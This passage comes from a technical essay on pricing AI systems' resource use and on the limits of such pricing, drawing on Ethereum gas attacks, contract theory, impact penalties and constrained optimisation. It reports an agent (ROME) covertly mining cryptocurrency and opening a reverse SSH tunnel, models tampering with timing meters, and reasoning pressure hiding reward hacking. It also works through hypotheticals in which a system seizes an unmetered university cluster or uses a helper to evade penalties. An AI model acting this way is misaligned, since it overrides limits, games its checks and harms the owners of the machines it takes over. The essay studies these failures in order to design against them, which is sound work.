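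*Markets and Computation* also acknowledges that for small enough transactions, even the simplest accounting would use more resources than it saved, and it lists adequate resource accounting among its open problems. Its case for markets rests partly on the observation that programs inside a computer need not cause pollution or affect anyone who hasn't consented. That may be true of programs that only trade memory with each other, but an agent with an email account and a credit card can affect people who haven't consented.

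### Work charged to nobody

An operating system can measure processor time precisely and still charge it to the wrong program. Banga, Druschel and Mogul studied this problem in web servers in *Resource containers* (1999). When data arrived from the network, the operating system interrupted whatever was running to process the data. Most systems charged that time to the interrupted process or to no process. A busy web server might also handle hundreds of connections inside one process, so even a correct total for the process couldn't show which customer was using the processor time.

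"Resource Containers" proposes keeping an account, called a resource container, for each activity, such as serving one customer, instead of for each process. When a program switches from one customer to another, it also switches accounts, and the operating system charges the work it does for that customer to the same account. In the paper's test, creating a new container for every request left the server's speed effectively unchanged.

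Correct accounting alone did not improve the service. On the original system, the main server process got more processor time than its competitors because some of its network work was not charged to it. Once Banga and colleagues corrected the accounts, it lost this advantage and delivered even fewer simple pages. Performance recovered only when they also limited competing programs' share of the processor. The containers charged resource use to the right activity, but someone still had to decide how much each activity could use.

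Attributing resource use is still a practical problem for AI agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents and found that operating-system work took 55–60% of the time, which a charge on tokens wouldn't cover. The agents' peak memory use was 15.4 times the average, so a meter that recorded only the average would miss the brief spikes that determine how large a machine they need. *AgentCgroup* therefore tracks and controls resources for each tool call. *TideSand* (2026) adapted that method for a comparison, but its containers didn't allow separate accounting for each call, so the smallest unit it could track was the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. A charge on the whole agent would still work there, but nobody could tell which of its actions had been wasteful.

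### Ethereum's price list

Ethereum offers the longest public record of a computer system charging strangers for every operation. It is a network of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records. Each operation costs a fixed number of units called gas, and users pay for gas in Ethereum's own currency, at a price per unit that they choose. Perez and Livshits, in *Broken Metre* (2020), describe a program that multiplies two by three and stores the answer. It uses 20,014 gas, including 20,000 for storage, in addition to the basic fee of 21,000 gas for any transaction.

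This meter does well on all five requirements. It has a unit, counts every operation, identifies who sent the program and requires the sender to set a maximum in advance. The program can't alter the count. If the program runs out of gas, the network cancels its effects and keeps the fee. The network can cancel the effects because everything the program changed is in the network's own records.

But the designers had to decide how much gas each operation should cost, and they set some prices far too low. Looking up the size of another program can force a computer to search its disk, yet it cost only 20 gas, so about 1,500 lookups cost less than a cent. In September 2016, attackers flooded the network with these lookups, and it produced new blocks of transactions at less than half its normal rate. When Perez and Livshits replayed the attack, each malicious transaction took between 20 and 80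 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one. A second attack filled up the computers' memory by using an operation that cost nothing and could create a new account each time.

In *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*, better known as EIP-150, Buterin (2016) proposed raising the price of the lookup from 20 gas to 700 and charging 5,000 for the free operation, plus the usual fee for any account it created. In *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, Swende (2016) asked the computers' operators to accept much smaller blocks in the meantime and announced a later change to remove the empty accounts the attackers had left. That same month, Buterin (2016) reported in *EIP-160* that the operation for raising numbers to a power was also underpriced, by a factor of about four to eight.

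Perez and Livshits found that the correlation between gas and storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91 after EIP-150 introduced the new prices, while the correlation between gas and processor time stayed at about 0.5. Division used the same amount of gas as multiplication but took nearly five times as long.

They then used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines its best attempts, to find programs that ran as slowly as possible for their price. These programs were on average more than 100 times slower than typical ones. One block of them used about 9.9 million gas and took 93 seconds to run, although the original prices assumed about 10 seconds. An ordinary optimizer had found the errors in the price list without any understanding of their cause. An AI system charged for resource use wouldn't seek out slow programs for their own sake, but it would favour any useful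 operation that was underpriced.

The publisher could cause the same problem with an accurate meter by setting the wrong price. Suppose a job needs either one GPU-hour, which actually costs $2, or 40 hours on ordinary processors, which cost 10 cents each. If the publisher mistakenly charges the system one cent per ordinary hour, the system will choose the ordinary processors because they appear to cost 40 cents in total. The job then costs the publisher $4 instead of $2, even though the meter recorded every hour correctly and the system optimized the score it was given. A wrong price can do as much damage as a missing one, and it is harder to notice because the resource appears to be covered.

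### Repricing in a changing system

In October 2019, researchers reported another attack on Ethereum's lookups. Swende and Szilagyi (2021) describe the attempts to fix it in *Dodging a bullet*. In tests, 10 million gas of lookups took 38 to 90 seconds, depending on the operation and the software, even though some lookups already cost 700 gas each. One proposal added a penalty for lookups that found nothing, but a computer has to do the lookup before it knows whether the penalty applies. An attacker could have one program call another to make the lookup, and leave the inner program too little gas to pay the penalty. The network would cancel the inner program, the outer one would try again, and each time the computer would do work that nobody had fully paid for. Agent libOS avoids this weakness by reserving the maximum first.

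The eventual solution charged more for the first lookup of an item in each transaction and less for later ones. The draft *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* (Buterin and Swende, 2020) set the first-lookup price at 2,600 gas for the operation that had cost 20 in 2016. In a test with 25 million gas, the new prices cut the attack's running time from 14.3 seconds to about 3.1. Faster data storage cut it to 1.5 seconds under the old prices, and the two together cut it to about 0.3. Swende and Szilagyi expected the running time to increase again on computers without the faster storage, because lookups take longer as Ethereum's records grow.

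A correct price can also become wrong when people use a system differently. Buterin (2024), in *EIP-7667*, explains that the original prices for hash functions, which turn data into short codes, reflected the time they take on an ordinary processor. Those prices are far too low for some newer systems that also produce a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, compared Ethereum with Base, a faster and cheaper network that inherited Ethereum's price list. Programs on Base read and compute more, while programs on Ethereum spend more of their gas on writing to storage, so one price list can't suit both. The mix of operations on Ethereum also shifted during 2025 as its capacity doubled, and manual repricing has tended to lag behind such changes.

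Heimbach and Babel also show how much stored data can grow when networks don't charge rent. Ethereum and Base each charge once for storage that every computer on the network then has to keep indefinitely. In 2025 the stored data grew by 30 gigabytes on Ethereum and 435 on Base. Under Drexler and Miller's scheme, programs would have had to keep paying for that space or lose it. An agent that pays once to open an account, or to place files on someone else's server, likewise faces no continuing charge for the storage it uses.

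*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, concludes that designers should treat gas prices as estimates and correct them regularly from measurements. Developers should treat the weights in an AI system's score the same way, and they may get less warning when the weights are wrong. Ethereum's pricing mistakes showed up as delays across the whole network, and the organization behind Ethereum pays people who report them.

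### Keeping the meter out of reach

The charge applies to the meter's reading, *m*, which may differ from the true use, *r*. The system's score is really

*N* = *V*(*r*) − *pm*

and the system can raise it by using less or by making the reading smaller. If it can falsify the reading at a cost of *c* and escape the whole charge, doing so pays whenever *c* is less than *pr*. Models scored on speed have interfered with the timing. This doesn't require any wish to deceive, because training reinforces whatever lowers the recorded time.

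A higher price increases what a system gains by tampering with the meter. At $2 an hour, a false reading on the publisher's million-dollar search saves at most $216 if the search stays the same length. At $20,000 an hour, the price that holds the search to 16 hours, a false reading saves $320,000 and also removes the limit on search time. The heavy weights that Drexler suggests for shaping a system therefore need a correspondingly secure meter.

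The system may need to see its meter reading to decide when to stop, but it should not be able to change the reading or choose which account is charged. Resource containers, as Banga and colleagues first described them, would fail the second requirement, because each program decides which account its work is charged to and can detach an account from the larger one that limits it. Banga and colleagues noted that a practical version would need access controls. Their design suited its purpose, since a web server's owner wants accurate accounts, but a system whose score falls with every charge would have a reason to move its work into somebody else's account.

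Agent libOS keeps its records outside the agent's normal reach, but anyone with direct access to the database can change them. An agent that could run programs with the same access might change them too. Zhang recommends putting such programs in a more strongly isolated environment. A developer can also have a separate machine do the counting, or compare the agent's log with records the agent doesn't help produce, such as a bank statement.

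Energy is a weak basis for charging because a power meter at the wall can't identify which of several agents was working. It is still useful as a check on the logs, since it can reveal that a computer was busy when every log shows it idle. But the meter covers only the developer's own machines, so it misses any work an agent does on a stranger's computer that it has gained the use of.

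## Resources that carry no price, and penalties meant to cover them

If an AI system's score deducts only for resource use recorded by the publisher's meters, using a stranger's computer doesn't lower the score. Raising the charge for the publisher's own machines then gives the system more reason to use the stranger's computer instead. Economists call this shift substitution. When one input becomes more expensive, buyers use less of it and more of whatever can replace it.

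Suppose that in the earlier $100 quotation search, with *k* at 0.1, the system can get into a poorly guarded, unmetered university cluster using $10 worth of charged effort. Every hour after that is free, so the system can run for hundreds of hours, almost certainly find the source and finish with a net value of up to $90. The table compares this with staying on the publisher's GPUs and following the stopping rule.

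| Charge per GPU-hour | Metered hours if it stays | Net value if it stays | Net value if it leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 46 | $94 | up to $90 | Stay |
| $0.20 | 39 | just over $90 | up to $90 | Stay, barely |
| $0.50 | 30 | $80 | up to $90 | Leave |
| $2 | 16 | $48 | up to $90 | Leave |
| $5 | 7 | $15 | up to $90 | Leave |

The switch comes just above $0.20. A publisher who raised the price from $0.19 to $0.21 would see metered search time drop from about 40 hours to nothing, and might well consider that a success. But the search would have moved to somebody else's machines, and total use would have gone up. Raising the price can therefore cause the behaviour the publisher wanted to prevent.

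If getting outside computers takes *F* dollars of charged effort, the system leaves whenever

*F* < (*p*/*k*)[1 + ln(*Bk*/*p*)]

The right-hand side is the total amount the charge takes away from the score. At $2 an hour it is $52, of which $32 is the bill for metered hours and $20 is the value lost by stopping while the chance of failure is still 20%. With $1 million at stake, the switch happens at less than 7 cents an hour. At $20,000 an hour, the price that limits the million-dollar search to 16 hours, the right-hand side is about $522,000. The system would then score higher by leaving, even if leaving took half a million dollars of charged effort.

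A fine for using outside computers helps if somebody can detect the use. A $1,000 fine with a 5% chance of detection adds $50 to the expected cost of leaving the metered machines. At $2 an hour, that is enough to keep the $100 search on them, but not the million-dollar search, where leaving saves $236.

The two sets of computers in this example do the same job, so the system moves entirely from one to the other. Some uncharged inputs are complements of the charged one, meaning the system uses them together. A GPU needs electricity and cooling, so a charge on GPU-hours reduces the use of both even if nobody meters them. The inputs to worry about are those that can replace GPU-hours. Besides other people's computers, these include the editor's time and the goodwill of archivists, since a system charged for searching can write to two hundred archives and have their staff search instead.

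### Paying only for what can be measured

Employers have the same problem when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

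In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the measurement is exact and the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C* is the worker's cost of effort, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ of its second derivatives gives how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The employer should therefore pay the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose a unit of test preparation is worth $10 to a school and displaces half a unit of other teaching, which is worth $16 a unit. The best rate is $2. If the other teaching is worth more than $20 a unit, the best rate is negative. If effort on one task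 makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the best rate is above $10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that offering no incentive can be best. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the job is worth nothing without some of that attention, that an hour spent on one activity is an hour lost to the other, and that the contractor is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor gives up some of the bonus for each hour spent on detail, and so spends no time on it, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because the contractor then spends no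 time on finishing promptly and works fewer hours overall.

A resource charge rewards an AI system for saving GPU-hours, which are measured. Nothing measures whether the system treats archivists considerately or leaves strangers' machines alone. If saving GPU-hours makes the system less careful about either, the formula implies that the publisher should charge less than a GPU-hour really costs. Drexler, by contrast, suggests that a developer can shape a system by pricing computation well above the market rate. Both can be right in different cases. A heavy charge is safer for a translation system that can't reach anything outside its own machine than for an agent with an email account and internet access.

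The contractor's result doesn't mean developers should abolish charges. It depends on a worker who will do some of everything for a fixed wage, whereas a pure optimizer with no charge would add machines as long as they improved the outcome. A language model may be more like the contractor, since training can give it habits that its current score doesn't reward. GPT-6 Astra told no lies in Andon Labs' vending test, although lying carried no penalty. Such habits might survive a light charge better than a heavy one, though this is a guess.

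Besides setting pay, an employer in the model can restrict what else the worker may do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions should be tightest where the main job is hardest to measure. They expect a firm to let a salesperson on commission do more personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to keep selling. An employer can also divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. The publisher could run the search on a system that is charged heavily for resources and has no internet access, and have a second system, under no pressure to save, write to the archives. The searching system would then have no outside resources to switch to, unless it could send the second system unlimited requests.

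### Objectives that leave something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of reward functions to people who write contracts. Both have to turn what they want into terms that can guide someone's behaviour, and both leave things out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an omission does when a machine optimizes the terms that were included.

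The model describes the world by *L* attributes, each of which people want more of. A constraint limits what is possible, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The machine's objective depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them.

The first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles at some final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its lowest level. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to raise an attribute the objective includes. That would increase the score, so the optimization could not have settled.

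The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, full optimization gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, overall value rises for a while before it falls, so an early test would have looked encouraging.

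The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective will push overall value below any chosen level, however low. This holds for every such objective exactly when, for each level, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, people can't keep their overall value up by trading an endless loss of one thing for an endless gain of another. Given that condition, some state scores highest on the incomplete objective among all the states that reach the chosen level. But the machine can score higher still by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, which takes overall value below that level.

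The same logic applies to the quotation search, even though its result is worth at most $100. Each free hour on the university cluster slightly raises the chance of success, so the system keeps running until the cluster is full. A small charge on every action limits this use. If starting another batch of jobs costs five cents in tokens, the system stops when another batch would add less than five cents of expected value.

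The ceiling on value also limits what the system could gain from all uncharged resources together. At $2 an hour it already nets $48, and it can never net more than $100, so those resources can add at most $52. It will therefore reject any plan that takes more than $52 of charged effort. The ceiling does not limit losses to other people, so an uncharged action that saves the system $1 may cost someone else $1 million.

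Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The objective could refer to the whole state of the world, including attributes nobody has listed. Or people could keep revising the objective as they see its effects on the attributes they care about, much as Ethereum's developers raised gas prices after each attack. In the model, regular revisions can produce gains even when the machine behaves as badly as its current objective allows. But people have to notice the damage and make each revision before it becomes too great.

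### Evidence from trained agents

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent that misused computing power during training. The agent, ROME, writes software and runs commands. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, the team checked them against its training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In one episode it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection started from inside a network that can give an outside computer a way in.

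Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle". The paper's account doesn't fit instrumental convergence, in which an agent would collect computing power to do its task better, because ROME was using up computing power rather than acquiring more. The task prompts hadn't asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. The team had already provided the GPUs, and mining diverted them from training.

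Substitution doesn't explain the case either, because ROME's reward included no charge for computing. The agent earned a positive reward only when its work passed every unit test, the small programs that check whether software behaves correctly. The training method then gave each stretch of activity, up to and including one tool call, a share of the credit:

*G* = *γ*^Δ × *R*

Here *R* is the final reward, Δ is the number of stretches between this one and the end, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. When *γ* is below 1, early steps in a long attempt earn less credit, which favours shorter attempts. But the formula counts tool calls, not the computing they trigger, so a command that starts a mining program on every available GPU counts the same as one that lists the files in a folder.

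Rewards of this type reinforce everything the agent did in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing to the result. That could have allowed mining to persist once it had appeared, but it doesn't explain why the agent began. A charge on GPU time would at least have worked against it. At $2 per GPU-hour, running eight GPUs for an hour would have subtracted $16 and added nothing to the task score. Drexler expects training to remove activity that is costly and irrelevant to the task, as the mining was, but the team paid for the computing and the agent's score didn't include the cost. The case is therefore a warning about giving an agent free computing, but it is little evidence of whether a charge would have worked. The team responded by building training examples in which an agent faces hidden security risks and avoids them.

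*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests the effects of reducing resource use more directly. In it, AI editors repeatedly rewrote agents' programs over 12 generations. The original agents already did every permitted task correctly, so an editor could improve them only by making them do the same work with fewer resources, for example by skipping checks. The researchers therefore measured safety separately, through effects hidden from the editing process. In tasks that depended on someone's consent, safety fell at first, then recovered after the fourth generation, when the routine tests expanded to the full public set. The recovery was much larger when the original editor made the changes than when each generation inherited its editor from the last.

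The same study tried a guard that stopped unauthorized actions as the program ran. The guard worked, but the rewritten programs could still miss work they were allowed to do, because blocking bad actions couldn't restore useful behavior lost in optimizing for low cost. The results also suggest that a safety check survives cost-cutting better if the tests cover it, which is the lesson employers would draw from the contractor.

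Google found a related problem in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers associated with it became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

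Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the reasoning included mentions of hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused those mentions to disappear in the first run. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the increase in hacking, which the rest of the reward may have encouraged anyway.

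The pressure depended on what the model wrote, not on the resources it used. Training reduced the visible sign of the behaviour but left the behaviour itself in place. A penalty on reasoning tokens could have a similar effect if it left other text unpenalised. For example, a coding model could do its working in its program's comments, and would then appear to use fewer resources. The small mathematics model that learned to make fewer tool calls may have shifted work in the same way.

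### Charging for effects instead of inputs

A developer can't list in advance every resource a system might use without penalty. Instead of adding a penalty for each resource, some researchers propose an impact penalty, which lowers the system's score according to how much it changes the world, whatever it uses to do so. This would satisfy Drexler's third premise, that side effects must lower the score, without anyone having to name the side effects.

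Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made an early proposal of this kind in 2017. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarize it, the system's objective includes a large penalty on the difference between two probability distributions. One describes how the world is likely to turn out given that the system exists, and the other how it would have turned out if the system had never existed. If *D* measures the distance between them and *μ* is the weight, the objective is

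*V* − *μD*(with the system, without it)

The publisher's search changes a footnote and a few electricity bills, so *D* is small. Taking over a university cluster delays research, alarms administrators and perhaps starts a police investigation, so *D* is larger, even if the objective doesn't mention universities.

The penalty also applies to useful effects. A world in which the book has the right footnote differs from the world without the system. If *μ* is high enough to rule out every kind of harm, it may also rule out finding the source. The designer also needs a description of the world detailed enough to include the harm, and a way to predict the world both with and without the system.

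*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the description of the world with a set of auxiliary goals. The system uses these goals only to measure how an action changes its ability to achieve them, and doesn't pursue them.

For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the system could collect towards that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then acted as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Let *a*₀ be a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula in this form:

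*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. Dividing by the denominator turns this total into a proportion, because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. The weight *λ* sets how much a given change lowers the score.

Suppose the publisher chooses two auxiliary goals unrelated to quotations and sets *λ* to $100. If the system does nothing, it could collect 10 units towards each goal.

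| Action | Attainable on goal 1 | Attainable on goal 2 | Proportional shift | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0% | $0 |
| Rent a GPU for the search | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1% | $1 |
| Damage an archive's catalogue | 7 | 9 | 20% | $20 |
| Take over the university cluster | 18 | 15 | 65% | $65 |

At the $2 price and with the extra $65 charge, taking over the cluster nets at most $25, while staying on metered machines nets about $47. The system therefore stays on the metered machines, even though no meter covers the cluster.

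AUP relates more closely to the original dispute than any ordinary resource charge. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that computers, money and influence help with almost any goal, a system that acquires them should become better at pursuing randomly chosen goals, which raises the penalty. The formula also assigns a number to future options, which had no agreed unit or practical method of measurement. It penalizes losses of ability as well as gains. Overman and Bayati explain that this helps avoid giving the system a reason to protect or manipulate particular abilities.

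### A test in the Game of Life

Researchers first tried AUP in small grid worlds, where each level contained one possible side effect and it happened immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes to life, dies or stays as it is, depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for its task. No cell can appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so walking past a pattern can disrupt it, and the disruption can spread long after the agent has left. According to the paper, AUP and similar measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to environments this large and changeable.

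Measuring the damage takes care when the grid changes by itself. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife keeps the grid running for a series of steps after the agent has finished and averages its state over those steps. SafeLife can also produce a penalty at every step of training, which its designers subtracted from the agent's reward. SARL instead used the same information to train a separate safety agent, intended to carry over to new tasks.

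*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife. The earlier version used many randomly generated auxiliary goals. Learning how well the agent could achieve each one in so large a world would have taken an impractical amount of experience, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. Agents trained with this penalty completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects caused by agents trained on the task reward alone.

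One arbitrary goal was enough, which is encouraging because it suggests that the designer needn't guess which side effects matter. But SafeLife is a game on a grid, with no money to earn and no computers to break into. It tests whether the penalty prevents clumsy damage, but not whether the penalty stops a capable system from gaining power that would help with its task.

### Baselines, helpers and weights

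AUP compares each action with doing nothing, and *Q* is the value of each option if the system acts as well as possible afterwards. The $65 charge in the table applies only if the system must take over the cluster now or lose the chance. If it could instead do nothing for one step and then take over the cluster, the value of doing nothing would already include the takeover, and the charge would be lower.

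With a discount of 1% per step, the difference between starting now and starting one step later is only about 1%, so the charge falls from $65 to about $1 for each step the takeover requires. If it requires ten steps, the system pays $10 in penalties and $10 in charged effort, nets up to $80 and still leaves the metered machines. Comparing each action with a long period of idleness would increase the charge, but the designer would then have to choose how long that period should be.

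Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the system never existed. It avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the search reveals that a rival publisher has credited the quotation to the wrong person. Without the system, nobody would have noticed the mistake, so the penalty is lower if the system conceals it or, when somebody else discovers it, undoes the effects of that discovery.

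Doing nothing can also cause harm. A system that stops halfway through moving the publisher's files to a new server may leave them unreadable. Overman and Bayati let the designer choose a different baseline for each situation, such as the action with the lowest known harm. This requires some knowledge of which actions are harmful, and an impact penalty was supposed to reduce the need for that knowledge.

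AUP may also miss power held by other agents, because it measures only what the system itself could achieve. Suppose the publisher's system writes a second program, tells it to find the quotation by any available means and gives up all control over it. This helper then takes over the cluster. The first system can't use the helper for either auxiliary goal, so its attainable rewards and its penalty hardly change. It would only have to make sure that the helper didn't obstruct its pursuit of those goals, since that would count as a loss. Agent libOS can add a helper's calls and tokens to its parent's account, but there is no comparable record of the power a helper has gained. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does cover the helper in principle, because the helper wouldn't exist in a world without the system.

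Someone also has to choose the weight *λ*. In the $100 example, ignoring the problem of delay, a weight of $100 keeps the system on metered machines. A weight of $10 reduces the charge for the takeover to $6.50, and the system leaves them. With $1 million at stake at $20,000 an hour, staying costs the system about $522,000 of net value, so the weight would have to exceed roughly $800,000 to keep it there. At that weight, renting a single GPU would incur a penalty of about $8,000.

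Overman and Bayati list the lack of a principled way to set *λ* among the main limitations of AUP, along with the work of computing each *Q* and the absence of any guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method replaces the *Q* values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The main system proposes several actions and scores them by its own objective, *U*. The software then carries out the one with the highest value of

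*U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ|*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

where *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*. The overseers don't have to agree on what the system should do. An action becomes expensive when their scores for it differ from their scores for the cautious baseline.

The weight adjusts itself while the system runs. After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the software sets

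*λ*(new) = *λ*(old) + *η*(ℓ − *α*)

where *α* is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and *η* is the size of the adjustment. Suppose *α* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.1. A harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. If harm occurs more often than once in 20 actions, the weight keeps rising until the system behaves more cautiously. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss comes down to the target, even if the situations that the system meets are chosen to be as difficult as possible. The proof requires the baseline action to be safe, because a high enough weight makes the system choose the baseline every time.

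The method was tested in two settings. In one, weaker overseers checked software repairs by a stronger agent that was deliberately trying to do harm. The other was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that record unethical choices. The violation rate closely matched the target in both. In the games, violations fell substantially while the system kept its reward.

This partly solves the problem of setting the weight, and unlike a price list, it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what a stranger's computer or an archivist's goodwill is worth. But the guarantee concerns average loss on a scale that stops at 1, so a disaster counts no more than any other action with the maximum loss, and a 5% target allows one such action in every 20. The method also depends on somebody reporting the harm. If the system takes over the university cluster and nobody notices, the software records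 a loss of zero and lowers the weight.

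## How a price differs from a hard budget cap

The publisher could also keep the searching system off the university cluster by cutting its internet connection. That works even if nobody would have noticed a takeover, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a weight. A blocked connection is a hard cap of zero. A hard cap is a fixed limit on use, enforced from outside the system, with no charge below it. Under a resource charge, the system can use more as long as the benefit to its objective outweighs the charge.

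A $2 price and a 16-hour cap stop the $100 search at the same point, but at different points once the stakes change. For some jobs, no price has the same effect as the cap.

### The price implied by a limit

If the publisher allows at most *L* GPU-hours, the system has to maximize *V*(*r*) while keeping *r* at or below *L*. The standard method, due to Lagrange, moves the limit into the objective:

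*V*(*r*) − *λ*(*r* − *L*)

Since *λL* is a constant, dropping it doesn't change the best *r*, and what remains is *V*(*r*) − *λr*, the net-value objective with a price of *λ*. When returns diminish, the right *λ*, called the cap's shadow price, is the marginal return at the limit, *V*′(*L*), or zero if the system would stop before the limit anyway. For a 10-hour cap on the $100 search, the shadow price is about $3.70 an hour, and a publisher who charged that price instead of setting a cap would also get 10 hours.

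The same link holds for an agent that makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action brings some reward and uses some of a resource, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected resource use below a limit *d*. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes two classical solution methods, both relying on theorems from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

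The first works with the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and expected use are both weighted sums of these shares, and linear equations describe which shares are possible. The whole problem is therefore a linear program. The second moves the limit into the objective and looks for the price that makes the agent's best score as low as possible:

min over *λ* ≥ 0 of max over *π* of *R*(*π*) − *λ*[*C*(*π*) − *d*]

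Here *π* is the agent's policy, *R* its expected reward and *C* its expected use. The result equals the most reward the agent could earn under the limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a recent proof, which assumes that some policy uses strictly less than the limit.

The same requirement also puts an upper bound on the shadow price. If doing nothing uses no resources and earns no reward, the shadow price is at most the best reward achievable under the limit *d*, divided by *d*. The 10-hour search has an expected value of $63, so its shadow price can't exceed $6.30 an hour.

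### Jobs that no price can hold to ten hours

The link between price and quantity is weaker when a job is all or nothing. Suppose finding the source takes exactly 20 hours of scanning and is worth $100. The system buys all 20 hours at any price below $5 an hour and none at any higher price. No single price yields 10 hours, because the first 19 hours are worth nothing without the twentieth. The economist Weitzman (1974) notes in a footnote to *Prices vs. Quantities* that prices and quantities can normally achieve the same results, but when returns increase with scale there may be no price that supports a given quantity.

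A cap of 10 hours on each job makes this search impossible, but it doesn't stop the system from using all 10 hours, since its objective doesn't penalize using them.

A limit on average use is less strict than a hard cap. The system can toss a coin, run the full 20 hours on heads and do nothing on tails, which averages 10 hours and $50 of value. The shadow price is $5 per hour, as the theory predicts. But at that price the system scores zero whether it searches always, never or half the time, so the price alone gives it no reason to choose the mixture. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) notes that the best policy in a constrained decision process can generally be a random mixture of a few deterministic policies.

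*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed set of prices reliably works. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a third place between them. Choosing at random between the available moves achieves this. But if the prices give one region more weight in the score than the other, the best-scoring agent neglects the region with less weight. If the prices make all three places equally valuable, every policy scores the same, including one that stays in a single region forever.

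Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent runs. For a limit on use, the rule becomes

*λ*(new) = max(0, *λ*(old) + *η*(*r* − *L*))

which resembles the adjustable weight that Overman and Bayati use for harm. Suppose the publisher has a long series of 20-hour searches, a limit of 10 hours on average, a starting price of 50 cents and an *η* of 10 cents. Each completed search raises the price by $1, so the system completes the first five. The price is then $5.50 and it skips the sixth, which lowers the price to $4.50, and from then on it completes every second search. Average use approaches 10 hours, although no search ever takes 10 hours.

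Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this kind of process meets its limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. But the publisher can't just keep the latest price, because any fixed price other than $5 again leads to either 20 hours every time or none.

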